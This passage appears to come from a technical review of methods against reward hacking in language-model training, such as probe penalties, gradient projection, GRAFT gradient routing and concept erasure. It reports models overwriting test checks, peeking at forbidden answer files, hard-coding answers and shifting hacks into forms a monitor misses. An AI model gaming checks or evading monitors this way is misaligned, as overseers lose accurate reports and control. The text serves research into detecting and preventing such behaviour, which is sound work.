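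On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on successful hacks detected attempts poorly, with AUCs between 13 and 65. A value below 50 means the monitor usually gave the honest answer the higher score. Monitors trained on attempts reached AUCs of 96 to nearly 100. Each comparison was between answers to the same problem, so a monitor couldn't do well by learning which problems are easy to hack.

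One version of the monitor scores every token with a linear readout from two layers and averages the eight highest scores. When Jiang and colleagues used the monitor as a strong penalty in GRPO, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. This suggests that the approach can reduce hacking below the 15–25% that remained in Wu and Tang's experiments. However, the environments differ, and Wu and Tang's figure is a share of all test problems, not of passing solutions.

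### The arithmetic game with a forbidden file

Fel and colleagues used a reward penalty in their arithmetic game, where Qwen3.5-9B could read the target number from a forbidden file. They took the highest reading at any token of a rollout, $M_i$, and standardised it within a group of 32 to get a score $s_i$. The new reward was

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_g s_i, \qquad \lambda_g = 0.4 \times \min\!\left(1,\, \frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}\right),$$

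where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the group's original rewards and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ is its value at the start of training.

If an answer's score is its highest token reading, padding can't lower it. Suppose a hack takes up 10 tokens with a reading of 5 each, and the other 90 tokens in the answer have a reading of 0. The average is 0.5, and adding 100 tokens with a reading of 0 would halve it, but the maximum would stay at 5.

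The factor $\lambda_g$ shrinks the penalty when the rewards in a group are similar. Without it, a group with identical rewards would get advantages of exactly $-s_i$, however small the penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The model would then learn only to lower its reading. The drawback is that a group in which every rollout opens the file and earns full reward gets no penalty. Unlike Wu and Tang's method, this one also gives extra reward to rollouts with below-average readings.

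They tried two kinds of direction. One was a probe trained on the moments when the original model called a tool, to distinguish forbidden calls from permitted ones. The other was a difference of means from synthetic examples of honest and hacked software tasks, unrelated to the game. Every version of the penalty nearly eliminated peeking at the file within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96–98% of the games without peeking.

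With a random direction, the model learned to open the file in every rollout, as it did under ordinary GRPO. This control, which Wu and Tang's experiments lacked, rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the rewards would have worked. Discarding the rollouts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs, which is consistent with what Wong and colleagues found with screening.

The game made honest success unusually easy. The prompt gave a range of numbers, and the target was always the lowest. A model that noticed this could earn full reward without touching the file, and Fel and colleagues count that as solving honestly. The penalty therefore had to move the model from one fully rewarded strategy to another. Wu and Tang's models had no such alternative on their harder LeetCode problems, which may partly explain why a good deal of hacking remained.

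Training with the penalties also reduced cheating on chess, which the models had never trained on. Fel and colleagues tested the models on 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary GRPO on the arithmetic game, it opened the file in 99%. After training with any of the penalties, it opened the file in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly.

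### Two ways to lower the penalty

A model can reduce its expected penalty by hacking less, or by changing its activations so that the same hack gets a lower score. Suppose it hacks with probability 0.4, a hack scores 5 and an honest answer scores 1. The expected score is $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.6$. The model can lower this to 1.8 either by halving its probability of hacking or by lowering the score of a hack from 5 to 3, but in the second case it still hacks as often as before.

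The gradient has a term for each. If $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of rollout $\tau$ and $s_\theta(\tau)$ is its score, the expected score is the sum of $\pi_\theta(\tau)\,s_\theta(\tau)$ over all possible rollouts, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

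The first term makes high-scoring rollouts less likely. The second changes the weights so that a given rollout scores lower.

A stop-gradient on the score detaches it, so only the first term remains. Wong and colleagues used their probe this way. If gradients flow through the score instead, it is attached and both terms apply.

Detaching the score removes the direct pressure on the activations, but they still change as a side effect of learning, because the same weights produce both the answers and the readings. The first term can also favour hacks whose wording scores lower. A trainer can go further and take the reading from a frozen model that processes the same text. Updates then can't change the reading for a given answer, although the model in training can still learn to write different text.

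Fel and colleagues tried detached, attached and frozen readings in the arithmetic game, and all three suppressed peeking. Using the attached reading badly damaged the original probe as a detector, which the peeking rate doesn't reflect. The frozen reading gave the best result on the chess puzzles, with 71% solved honestly.

The choice made more difference to behaviour in their experiment on harmful requests, where the reward consisted only of the penalty. The two models started with harmfulness scores of 0.70 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with an attached probe lowered these to 0.16 and 0.19. Training with a difference of means read from a frozen copy lowered both to 0.01, but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. They ran each setting once, and the two methods used different directions as well as applying them differently.

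In some of their other runs, they separated the two factors by reading every direction from the frozen copy. They also started the model's answer with a few words of compliance, which makes refusing harder. Harmfulness was 0.04 and 0.02 after training with the difference of means, but at least 0.31 after training with a probe. A direction's accuracy as a detector may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works in training, even when the trainer uses the direction only to score answers.

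Both models eventually exploited the frozen reading. After 400 updates for one and 1,000 for the other, they answered harmful requests with long moralising passages or strings of refusals, which scored as harmless. They answered only 40% and 58% of harmless requests. A coding task gives some protection against this kind of exploit, because an answer that refuses to write code fails the tests.

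## Restricting which gradients reach the weights

A trainer can also limit what each update does to the weights, without changing the activations or rewards. Gradient projection removes part of every gradient. Gradient routing sends the gradients from suspected hacks to a part of the network that the trainer later deletes.

### Directions in a weight update

A direction in activation space is a vector, but a weight update is a matrix, so it has directions on both its input side and its output side. A layer with weights $W$ turns an activation $h$ into $Wh$, and an update $\Delta W$ changes that output by $\Delta W h$. Take the update

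$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $h = (1, 1)$, the update changes the output by $(6, 3)$, and for $h = (2, -1)$, it changes nothing. The change is always $(2, 1)$, the update's output direction, multiplied by the dot product of $h$ with $(1, 2)$, the input direction.

Suppose hacking lies along $v = (1, 0)$, and the layer's output for $h = (1, 1)$ was $(5, 1)$ before the update. Directional ablation deletes the first number whenever the model runs, so the output after the update is $(0, 4)$. Gradient projection deletes $v$ from the update instead:

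$$(I - vv^\top)\,\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is then $(5, 4)$. The layer keeps whatever it already did along $v$ but doesn't learn to do more of it.

A trainer who knows a good direction but not the bad ones can keep only the good one. If $u = (1, 0)$ is a trusted direction, the update becomes

$$uu^\top \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

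and the output is $(11, 1)$.

In two dimensions, deleting one direction is the same as keeping the other. But in a layer with 2,000 outputs, deleting one direction leaves 1,999 that a hack could use, while keeping only one restricts everything the model has to learn to that direction. The trainer therefore needs to know either all the directions a hack could use, in order to delete them, or the ones that honest learning needs, in order to keep them.

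*AsFT* (2025) is a method for preserving a model's safety training during later fine-tuning. It keeps updates along a trusted direction because harmful data varies too much to have one reliable direction to remove. It penalises the part of the update at right angles to the trusted direction instead of deleting it, so the model can still learn something there if the benefit on the training data outweighs the penalty.

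Projection can also be applied to a layer's inputs. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each update on the right by a matrix that removes the input directions typical of harmful prompts. This preserves the layer's response to those prompts while letting its response to others change. The method would be hard to use against reward hacking, because the prompts that allow a hack are often the same problems the model is supposed to get better at.

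### Trusted-direction gradient alignment

Deng and colleagues keep trusted output directions. Their method builds on a finding by Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, who compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For each weight matrix, they split the total change with a singular value decomposition,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i r_i^\top.$$

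Each term is an update like the one in the example, with one output direction $u_i$ and one input direction $r_i$. The terms are ordered from strongest ($\sigma_1$) to weakest. Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest term, rescaled it to the size of the full change and added it to the original model. This recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average.

Deng and colleagues tested whether this dominant direction changes differently when a model learns to hack by comparing the strongest output direction at step 20 with the one at step 80. In a clean run, the similarity between the two averaged about 0.8 in nearly all types of weight matrix. In a hacking run it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in a few layers it fell below 0.1. They conclude that hacking is a drift away from the model's natural learning direction.

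The rotation has a simpler explanation, though. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model settled on the hack within about 50 steps, so it changed strategy between the two checkpoints. Switching from one honest strategy to another might produce just as much rotation.

Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, has four steps:

1. Train the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data, and record how each weight matrix changes.
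2. Decompose each change and put the $K$ strongest output directions into the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Give each direction a weight $\alpha_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, and put these weights on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$.
4. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient $G$ with $G' = U\Lambda U^\top G$.

In the last step, $U^\top G$ keeps only the part of the gradient along each trusted direction, so the rest never reaches the weights. $\Lambda$ then scales the parts that are kept, and $U$ turns them back into a matrix of the original shape.

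They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with about 24,000 maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The true reward measures performance with the loophole removed. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two methods that don't use a trusted direction. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that still perform well after a small change.

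| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All the methods reached a similar peak, but only the models trained with projection were still solving problems honestly after two passes through the data.

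The rank $K$ sets how much freedom the model has. With rank 1, the model didn't settle on the hack within 400 steps, while with ranks 5 and 10 it did so at about step 200. Rank 10 had the highest peak true reward, but the differences between ranks are too small to mean much. If the reward is the share of correct answers on the 1,498 held-out problems, each figure has a standard error of about 0.013.

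The two-epoch column also makes the higher ranks look better. Each update used eight rollouts on each of 256 problems, or 2,048 in total, so an epoch takes about 95 steps. The second epoch therefore ends around step 190, just before the models with ranks 5 and 10 started to hack. A third epoch might have made their results much worse.

The method restricts the output directions of the update but not the input directions, which could explain why they eventually did. In the example above, the trusted update can have any numbers in its top row, so the layer can learn to produce a trusted output in response to the loophole. Adding trusted directions increases the number of outputs a hack can use this way.

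### Whether the trusted directions matter

The projection also makes the gradient smaller, and a model that learns more slowly will take longer to discover a hack. The weights in $\Lambda$ add up to 1, so they shrink the gradient even where the projection removes nothing. Suppose both directions in the two-dimensional example are trusted, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad G' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 3 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

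and its overall size falls from 5 to 3.4. With ten equally strong directions, each part of the gradient would shrink to a tenth.

How much this slows learning depends on the optimiser, which Deng and colleagues don't name. In plain gradient descent, a smaller gradient means a smaller step. Adam's rescaling would cancel most of the shrinking. It would also change the update's direction, as it does with directional ablation, so part of the update would fall outside the trusted subspace and the method would be a looser constraint than the formula suggests.

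There is some evidence that controlling gradient size can reduce hacking by itself. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to maximise

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This doesn't just take smaller steps. It steers training towards regions where the reward changes little when the weights do, and they argue that hacks are often narrow peaks outside such regions.

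In one experiment, a small language model judged answers to school maths problems, and the model in training learned to fool it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as the hacking began. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 1.9% of the problems without regularisation, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the same technique only delayed the collapse. They may have used too weak a penalty, since they don't describe tuning its strength as Ackermann and colleagues did. The loophole may also be a different kind of hack. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a wrong answer if its peak is broad, and a loophole that works on every problem might have a broad peak. In either case, the failure is modest evidence that projection does more than limit the size of the gradient.

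But it isn't evidence that the *trusted* directions matter, because Deng and colleagues report no run with a random subspace of the same rank. If a random subspace delayed hacking just as long and the model solved as many problems, the clean data would be adding nothing. If it delayed hacking just as long but the model learned less, the trusted directions would be helping the model learn the task but not helping prevent the hack. A comparison with ordinary training at a lower learning rate would also help, since three methods for preventing sycophancy did no better than that in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

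Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested a closely related idea with random controls. They found the strongest directions in the weight change from a model's safety training. Then they fine-tuned the model on other data and kept only the part of the new update that lay in those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, this should have preserved useful learning and filtered out harmful learning.

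Restricting an update to the safety directions increased both usefulness and harmfulness more than restricting it to random ones. In one test, where four-fifths of the new data was maths and one-fifth was harmful answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with half of the directions kept. It solved 55% of maths problems with the safety directions and 52% with random ones. Its harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.80 with the safety directions and 1.68 with random ones. Removing the safety directions from an update lowered both usefulness and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions are simply the ones in which weight changes affect behaviour most.

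Trusted maths directions could have the same problem, in which case a model could learn a hack through them as easily as honest reasoning. However, Ponkshe and colleagues filtered finished updates from supervised training, whereas Deng and colleagues filtered every gradient during reinforcement learning, so their model could adjust to the constraint as it learned.

Another concern is that Deng and colleagues compute their trusted directions from supervised steps. They cite Cai and colleagues' finding of a single dominant direction as motivation, but that direction appeared only after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the same models changed the weights far more, and recovering its gains took many directions. Directions from supervised steps might still be useful, but these results give little reason to expect them to match the ones that clean reinforcement learning would follow.

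The method also needs clean data, which is easy to get for school maths but much harder to get for tasks that developers can't check reliably. Even clean examples may lack a direction that the model needs for a new skill. Deng and colleagues mention positive early results from updating the trusted directions during training, which might help with this, but developers would have to be sure that the model wasn't already hacking when they computed the new directions.

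### Gradient routing

Projection tries to keep the hack out of the weights altogether. Gradient routing lets the model learn it, but in a place chosen in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. For each example, the trainer chooses a mask $m$ for a part of the network and replaces that part's activation $a$ with

$$m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{sg}(a),$$

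where sg is a stop-gradient. The result always equals $a$, so the model's output doesn't change. With $m = 1$ the example updates the weights behind $a$ as usual, and with $m = 0$ its gradient stops there.

Cloud and colleagues restricted gradients to create a direction instead of searching for one. While training a language model from scratch, they limited the gradients from the word "California" to the first entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely associated with that entry included "California" as well as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they had not restricted. They call this absorption. Once some features for a topic exist in one place, the model also uses them for related text, which reduces the training pressure to learn them again elsewhere.

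Absorption would make routing useful against reward hacking, because nobody can label every hack. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured it by training a model on English and Spanish stories, routing the Spanish to a few designated neurons and one attention head in each layer, and then deleting those parts. When a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled, the remaining network performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced larger relative updates in the designated weights than in the rest. The models were small, with at most 254 million parameters, and the labels were missing at random.

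Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, in a tiny grid world with a square to seek and a square to avoid. The reward distinguished the two only in some episodes, and the model's input showed which ones. Ordinary training taught the model to avoid the bad square in those episodes and go there in the others. With routing, each behaviour developed in its own module. With 5% of the squares under supervision, the module that avoided the bad square worked about as well on its own as the other methods did with 30%.

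### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues applied the idea to reward hacking in language models with a method called GRAFT. They add two sets of new neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, to every layer of a model and train only these neurons.

1. The model generates rollouts with both adapters switched on.
2. A monitor flags some of the rollouts as hacks. Their rewards stay the same.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength.
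4. On a separate set of problems, preferably without loopholes, the model trains with the retain adapter alone, so that it learns to work without the other one.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

GRAFT leaves flagged rollouts out of the mean reward when it computes advantages for the retain adapter. If a GRPO group of four contains two flagged hacks and an honest success that each earn 1, and a failure that earns 0, only the success and the failure update the retain adapter. The mean over all four is 0.75, which would give the success an advantage of +0.58 and the failure −1.73, so the adapter would learn mostly what not to do. Leaving the hacks out of the mean changes these advantages to +1.15 and −1.15.

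Adam would largely cancel the effect of doubling or blocking some of an adapter's gradients, so Ward and colleagues estimate the size of the gradients as if no routing had taken place.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle from their test of preventative steering. The model can hack the puzzle by replacing the check on its solution with one that always passes, removing the rule that it must use each number once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every replaced check but neither of the other two hacks. After initial fine-tuning, the model hacked in 4.7% of rollouts.

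With a reward penalty on flagged rollouts, the model stopped replacing the check but removed the rule in about 26% of rollouts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of rollouts during training, but deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%. The model's solve rate when tested without a loophole was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When Ward and colleagues updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one, hacking remained at about 22%, so much of the reduction came from the routing.

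Wong and colleagues prevented hacking completely by using a probe as a penalty, but their monitor made different kinds of errors from Ward and colleagues' monitor. A model can't easily exploit random mistakes, but it can learn to use a kind of hack that the monitor always misses. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings where penalties fail for this reason, so their results don't show how often that happens in practice. In a version of the puzzle where only half the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

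GRAFT was also tested on SmolLM2-135M in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor misses only "indeed". A reward penalty taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested, but its models were often worse at the task than those trained with a penalty.

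### The 32-billion-parameter test

The largest test used supervised training on long coding sessions written by other models. Half of the sessions contained a hack, and Ward and colleagues labelled a random fifth of that half. They trained Qwen3-32B on all the sessions, but let the labelled hacks update only the forget adapter. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks whose grading had known weaknesses.

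The model trained with GRAFT cheated on none of the tasks when the prompt explicitly told it to cheat. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30%, and a model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. The GRAFT model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest sessions.

Without that instruction, most methods kept cheating below about 5%, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Each method was trained with only one seed. Even with no variation between seeds, zero cases in 99 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test also didn't cover exploration, because the training data was fixed and the model couldn't discover new hacks. Ward and colleagues add that a model that never hacks when told to hack isn't necessarily desirable, since it is ignoring an instruction.

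### Why unflagged hacks disappear

Unflagged hacks still earn full reward and update the retain adapter, so it isn't obvious why GRAFT works on them. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms.

- **Less exploration.** If the model already earns full reward from hacks that the monitor flags, another kind of hack brings no extra reward and may never become common. This fits the Countdown-Code results, where the unflagged kinds didn't develop. It can't explain the supervised test, or the toy environments where the model produced unflagged hacks throughout training.
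- **Inoculation.** The forget adapter may make all kinds of hacking more likely, including unflagged ones, so the retain adapter has less left to learn from them. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. If the forget adapter raises $p$ from 10% to 95%, this factor falls from 0.9 to 0.05.
- **Absorption.** An unflagged hack may mostly strengthen hacking features that already exist in the forget adapter.

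Evidence for the last two is limited. GRAFT beat inoculation adapters in the supervised test, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the whole explanation. But when Ward and colleagues looked for absorption in their toy environments, the gradients separated less clearly between the adapters than Shilov and colleagues had found.

The forget adapter seems to learn something broader than a single hack. With the adapter in place, the model trained on Countdown-Code also hard-coded answers in a set of LeetCode problems, a hack that is impossible in Countdown-Code. It hacked about 40% of these problems, compared with 11.5% for the original model, and deleting the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. But the transfer depended on the format, and in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the hack rate stayed close to the original model's even with the adapter.

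### When routing fails

GRAFT can fail to remove hacking if the flagged hacks have too little in common with the unflagged ones. In a toy addition task, Ward and colleagues swapped the two groups, so that the monitor caught only what it had previously missed. After they deleted the forget adapter, the hacking rate was still about 60%. At the start of training, the new monitor could catch only about a fifth of the hacks in that task. By contrast, GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the original monitor randomly missed 90% of the hacks it could detect. The variety of the flagged hacks may therefore matter more than their number.

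The method can also remove some of what the model learns about the task, because honest rollouts update both adapters and part of that learning may be lost when the forget adapter is removed. Training on separate problems with the retain adapter alone is meant to prevent this. Leaving out that step made no significant difference in Countdown-Code but reduced performance to almost nothing in two of the toy environments.

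Routing leaves the rewards unchanged, so it also doesn't increase the incentive for honest attempts. If every rollout is a hack, the model has no honest solutions to learn from. This happened in a sorting task where the prompts that allowed the hack were hard to distinguish from the others, and the model attempted it on all of them. A reward penalty did slightly better there because it gave the model an incentive to sort honestly on more of the prompts. The two methods can be combined, and in their main toy experiments Ward and colleagues penalised flagged hacks while training only the retain adapter.

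### Starting the adapters from a hacking vector

GRAFT needs a monitor, and the independent researcher who worked on Qwen3-4B hoped to use a hacking vector as one, but the vectors classified rollouts too inaccurately. The researcher then dropped the monitor and used the vector only to choose the starting weights of two adapters, one intended for hacks and the other for honest solutions.

These were low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add $BAh$ to a layer's output, where $h$ is the activation entering the layer and $A$ and $B$ are small matrices. If $g$ is the gradient at that output, the gradient for $B$ is $g(Ah)^\top$, so an adapter learns most from activations that make $Ah$ large. If $A = (1, 0)$, for example, a hack with activation $(3, 1)$ gives $Ah = 3$, while an honest answer with activation $(0, 4)$ gives 0 and doesn't change $B$. A well-chosen $A$ could therefore separate the gradients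 of hacks from those of honest answers without anyone labelling a rollout, at least until training changes $A$.

After 30 steps on the LeetCode problems with the overwritable tests, the model hacked 52.9% of the time with both adapters on. Resetting the hacking adapter to its starting weights reduced this to 19.5%, and the model then solved 17.2% of the problems.

A control makes it unclear how much of this came from the vector. When the researcher reversed the vector's sign, so that the adapter meant for hacks started from the honest end, the final model still hacked only 22% of the time and solved 15%. With 32 test prompts, the difference between 19.5% and 22% could easily be chance. Resetting half of what a model has learned in 30 steps may remove much of the hacking regardless of which half is reset.

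Another reason for caution is that LoRA separated behaviours less well than added neurons did when Ward and colleagues tried it in GRAFT. Two LoRA adapters on the same layer add up to a single change in one weight matrix. If neither had a limit on its rank, every unrouted rollout would update both identically, whatever their starting weights. The label-free method routes no rollouts, so only the adapters' low rank allows them to specialise. Added neurons might suit this method better. Starting the adapters from the vampire vector would show whether the hacking vector contributes anything.

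## Whether the behaviour returns by another route

Most of the experiments described so far measured behaviour after a fixed, fairly short amount of training. A constraint that works up to that point may fail later, because training can restore the behaviour through features or layers that the constraint doesn't cover. The clearest evidence of this comes from experiments on emergent misalignment and on photographs of birds. It is less certain how much of this evidence applies to reward hacking.

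### The rerouting argument

The argument has three premises.

1. The training objective still favours the behaviour. A constraint on activations leaves the data and the reward as they were, so a model that shows the behaviour still gets a lower loss or a higher reward.
2. The constraint covers only some directions. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a penalty on 20 directions leaves more than 4,000 others free.
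3. Gradient descent strengthens any remaining path that lowers the loss.

A linear model shows how they combine. Suppose a network can write a concept along two directions, and the trainer holds its strength along the first at zero. The strength along the second is $b$, which carries no penalty. The output depends on the total, and the training data call for a total of 1, so the loss is $\tfrac12(1-b)^2$. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent gives

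$$b \leftarrow b + 0.5\,(1-b).$$

$b$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 over three steps. The network now expresses seven-eighths of the concept, but the reading along the first direction is still zero.

The network doesn't have to hide anything for the behaviour to return by another route. The gradient only follows the paths along which the loss keeps falling, so Fel and colleagues call the process circumvention instead of obfuscation.

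The conclusion is weaker if one of the premises holds only in part. If an honest feature already supplies 0.9 of the required total, the remaining error is 0.1, and $b$ goes to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875 without passing 0.1. If the trainer also penalises the second direction by adding $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$ to the loss, $b$ settles at $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.1 for $\lambda = 9$. So, by this argument, we should expect a pressure towards the behaviour, but its size depends on the case.

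### BLOCK-EM over several epochs

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their penalty on 20 SAE latents prevented most emergent misalignment during one epoch of training on the bad financial advice. When they kept training, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. With a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after two epochs, compared with 40% after one epoch with no penalty.

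The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents had not become active again on the training examples. But training computed the penalty only on financial advice, so the latents might still have become active on the unrelated questions.

The first premise may not hold here, because a model can give bad financial advice without being misaligned in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that it does hold. The study tried different learning schedules on a narrow task to look for a solution that fits the task without broad misalignment. It found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. However, BLOCK-EM's one-epoch runs were much better aligned with only modestly higher training loss. The objective therefore probably favours broad misalignment only slightly, though even a slight preference can matter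 over thousands of updates.

### Three explanations and their tests

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return, which could all be true at once.

The SAE's dictionary stays fixed while fine-tuning changes the model, so a latent that controlled misalignment at the start might no longer do so. The researchers checked whether the SAE could still rebuild the layer-20 activations during the longer training, and it remained accurate. Earlier work had also found that SAE features mostly keep their function when a base model becomes a chat model. The researchers call the reconstruction test a sanity check, which seems right, because an SAE can rebuild activations well even if a particular latent's effect on behaviour has changed. A more direct test would be to steer the model along the original 20 latents after misalignment had returned.

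The layers after the penalty might have learned to produce misalignment from the information layer 20 still passed on. To test this, the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the longer training. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't require changes in those layers.

They also used activation patching. While the model whose misalignment had returned was running, they replaced some of its activations with the original model's. In one test, they replaced the prompt's activations at a single layer and then let the model answer normally. Patching an early layer reduced misalignment more than patching a late one. In the other test, they replaced the layer-20 activation of each new token as the model wrote its answer. Misalignment fell from about 32% to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights could not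 produce the misalignment alone.

Patching swaps the whole activation, including anything the early layers had learned about giving bad advice. The result places the cause at or before layer 20 but doesn't identify the directions involved. The later layers may also have amplified a weak signal from the earlier ones.

The remaining explanation is that the 20 latents never covered all the directions in layer 20 that can carry misalignment. To look for others, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their selection method, comparing the original model with the one whose misalignment had returned. They found 20 new latents that could still induce and repair misalignment. On a score that adds these two effects, the new latents averaged 14 points and the original ones averaged 24. The true difference may be slightly smaller, since the second model probably had less misalignment to repair.

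They then trained again with a penalty on 100 latents drawn from both comparisons. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 latents at every stage of training and every penalty strength they tried, but the larger set only partly restored the protection.

This is good evidence that 20 latents were too few, but weaker evidence that training had moved misalignment into the latents found afterwards. In the one-epoch tests, larger sets generally suppressed more misalignment, and for sets of equal size it made little difference which pair of models the latents came from, so a similarly large set chosen only from the original comparison might have done just as well.

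A trainer could repeat the procedure, but each round requires a training run in which the misalignment comes back, then another search and another run. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that a strong penalty on a large set of latents can destabilise training, so the set can't grow indefinitely unless the trainer weakens the penalty on each latent.

### Birds and their backgrounds

Fel and colleagues tracked a concept more closely in their experiment with bird photographs, where the background perfectly predicted the label. They kept recomputing the background direction from the 64 birds shown against both backgrounds while they penalised the image model's reliance on it. They judged behaviour by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst.

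In some runs the penalty stayed on the original direction, and the recomputed direction gradually turned away from the original. The recomputed direction hardly moved without a penalty, so the penalty was responsible. The network had started to represent the background along a direction where using it incurred no penalty. Even so, worst-group accuracy rose well above the 51.6% of ordinary training, so the model didn't go back to relying on the background as heavily as before.

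In other runs, information about the background partly disappeared from the activations. This happened when the penalty tracked the direction as it moved and used the Gradient × Input form, which training can lower by shrinking the reading. For each type of bird, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged. Under the plain gradient penalty, which doesn't include the reading, these averages moved but stayed apart.

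Even under Gradient × Input, the erasure was incomplete. Newly trained probes still detected the background with an AUC of 84, down from 98, and nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones. In ResNet-50, an older type of image model, the same penalty left the background easy to detect. Erasure is acceptable as far as behaviour is concerned, since a model can't use a background it no longer represents.

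The concept could also survive in a form that no linear probe can detect. This happened with methods designed to erase a concept, but not with the reliance penalties.

### Erasing a concept with INLP and LEACE

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

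They tried using it to remove gender from vectors that represent single words. At first a linear classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in these vectors, whereas earlier work had removed only the direction from "he" to "she".

INLP may need so many rounds partly because each round removes the direction of a classifier's weights. In the earlier two-number example comparing probes with the difference of means, removing the probe's direction left the hacked and honest answers with different averages, so another linear classifier could still detect a difference.

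*LEACE* (2023) avoids this problem by working with the averages directly. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change. For a concept that is either present or absent, it amounts to

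$$h' = h - \big(g \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,d, \qquad g = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}d}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d},$$

where $d$ is the difference of means, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ records how the activations vary. The vector $g$ works like a probe that estimates how much of the concept is present, and the method subtracts that amount along $d$.

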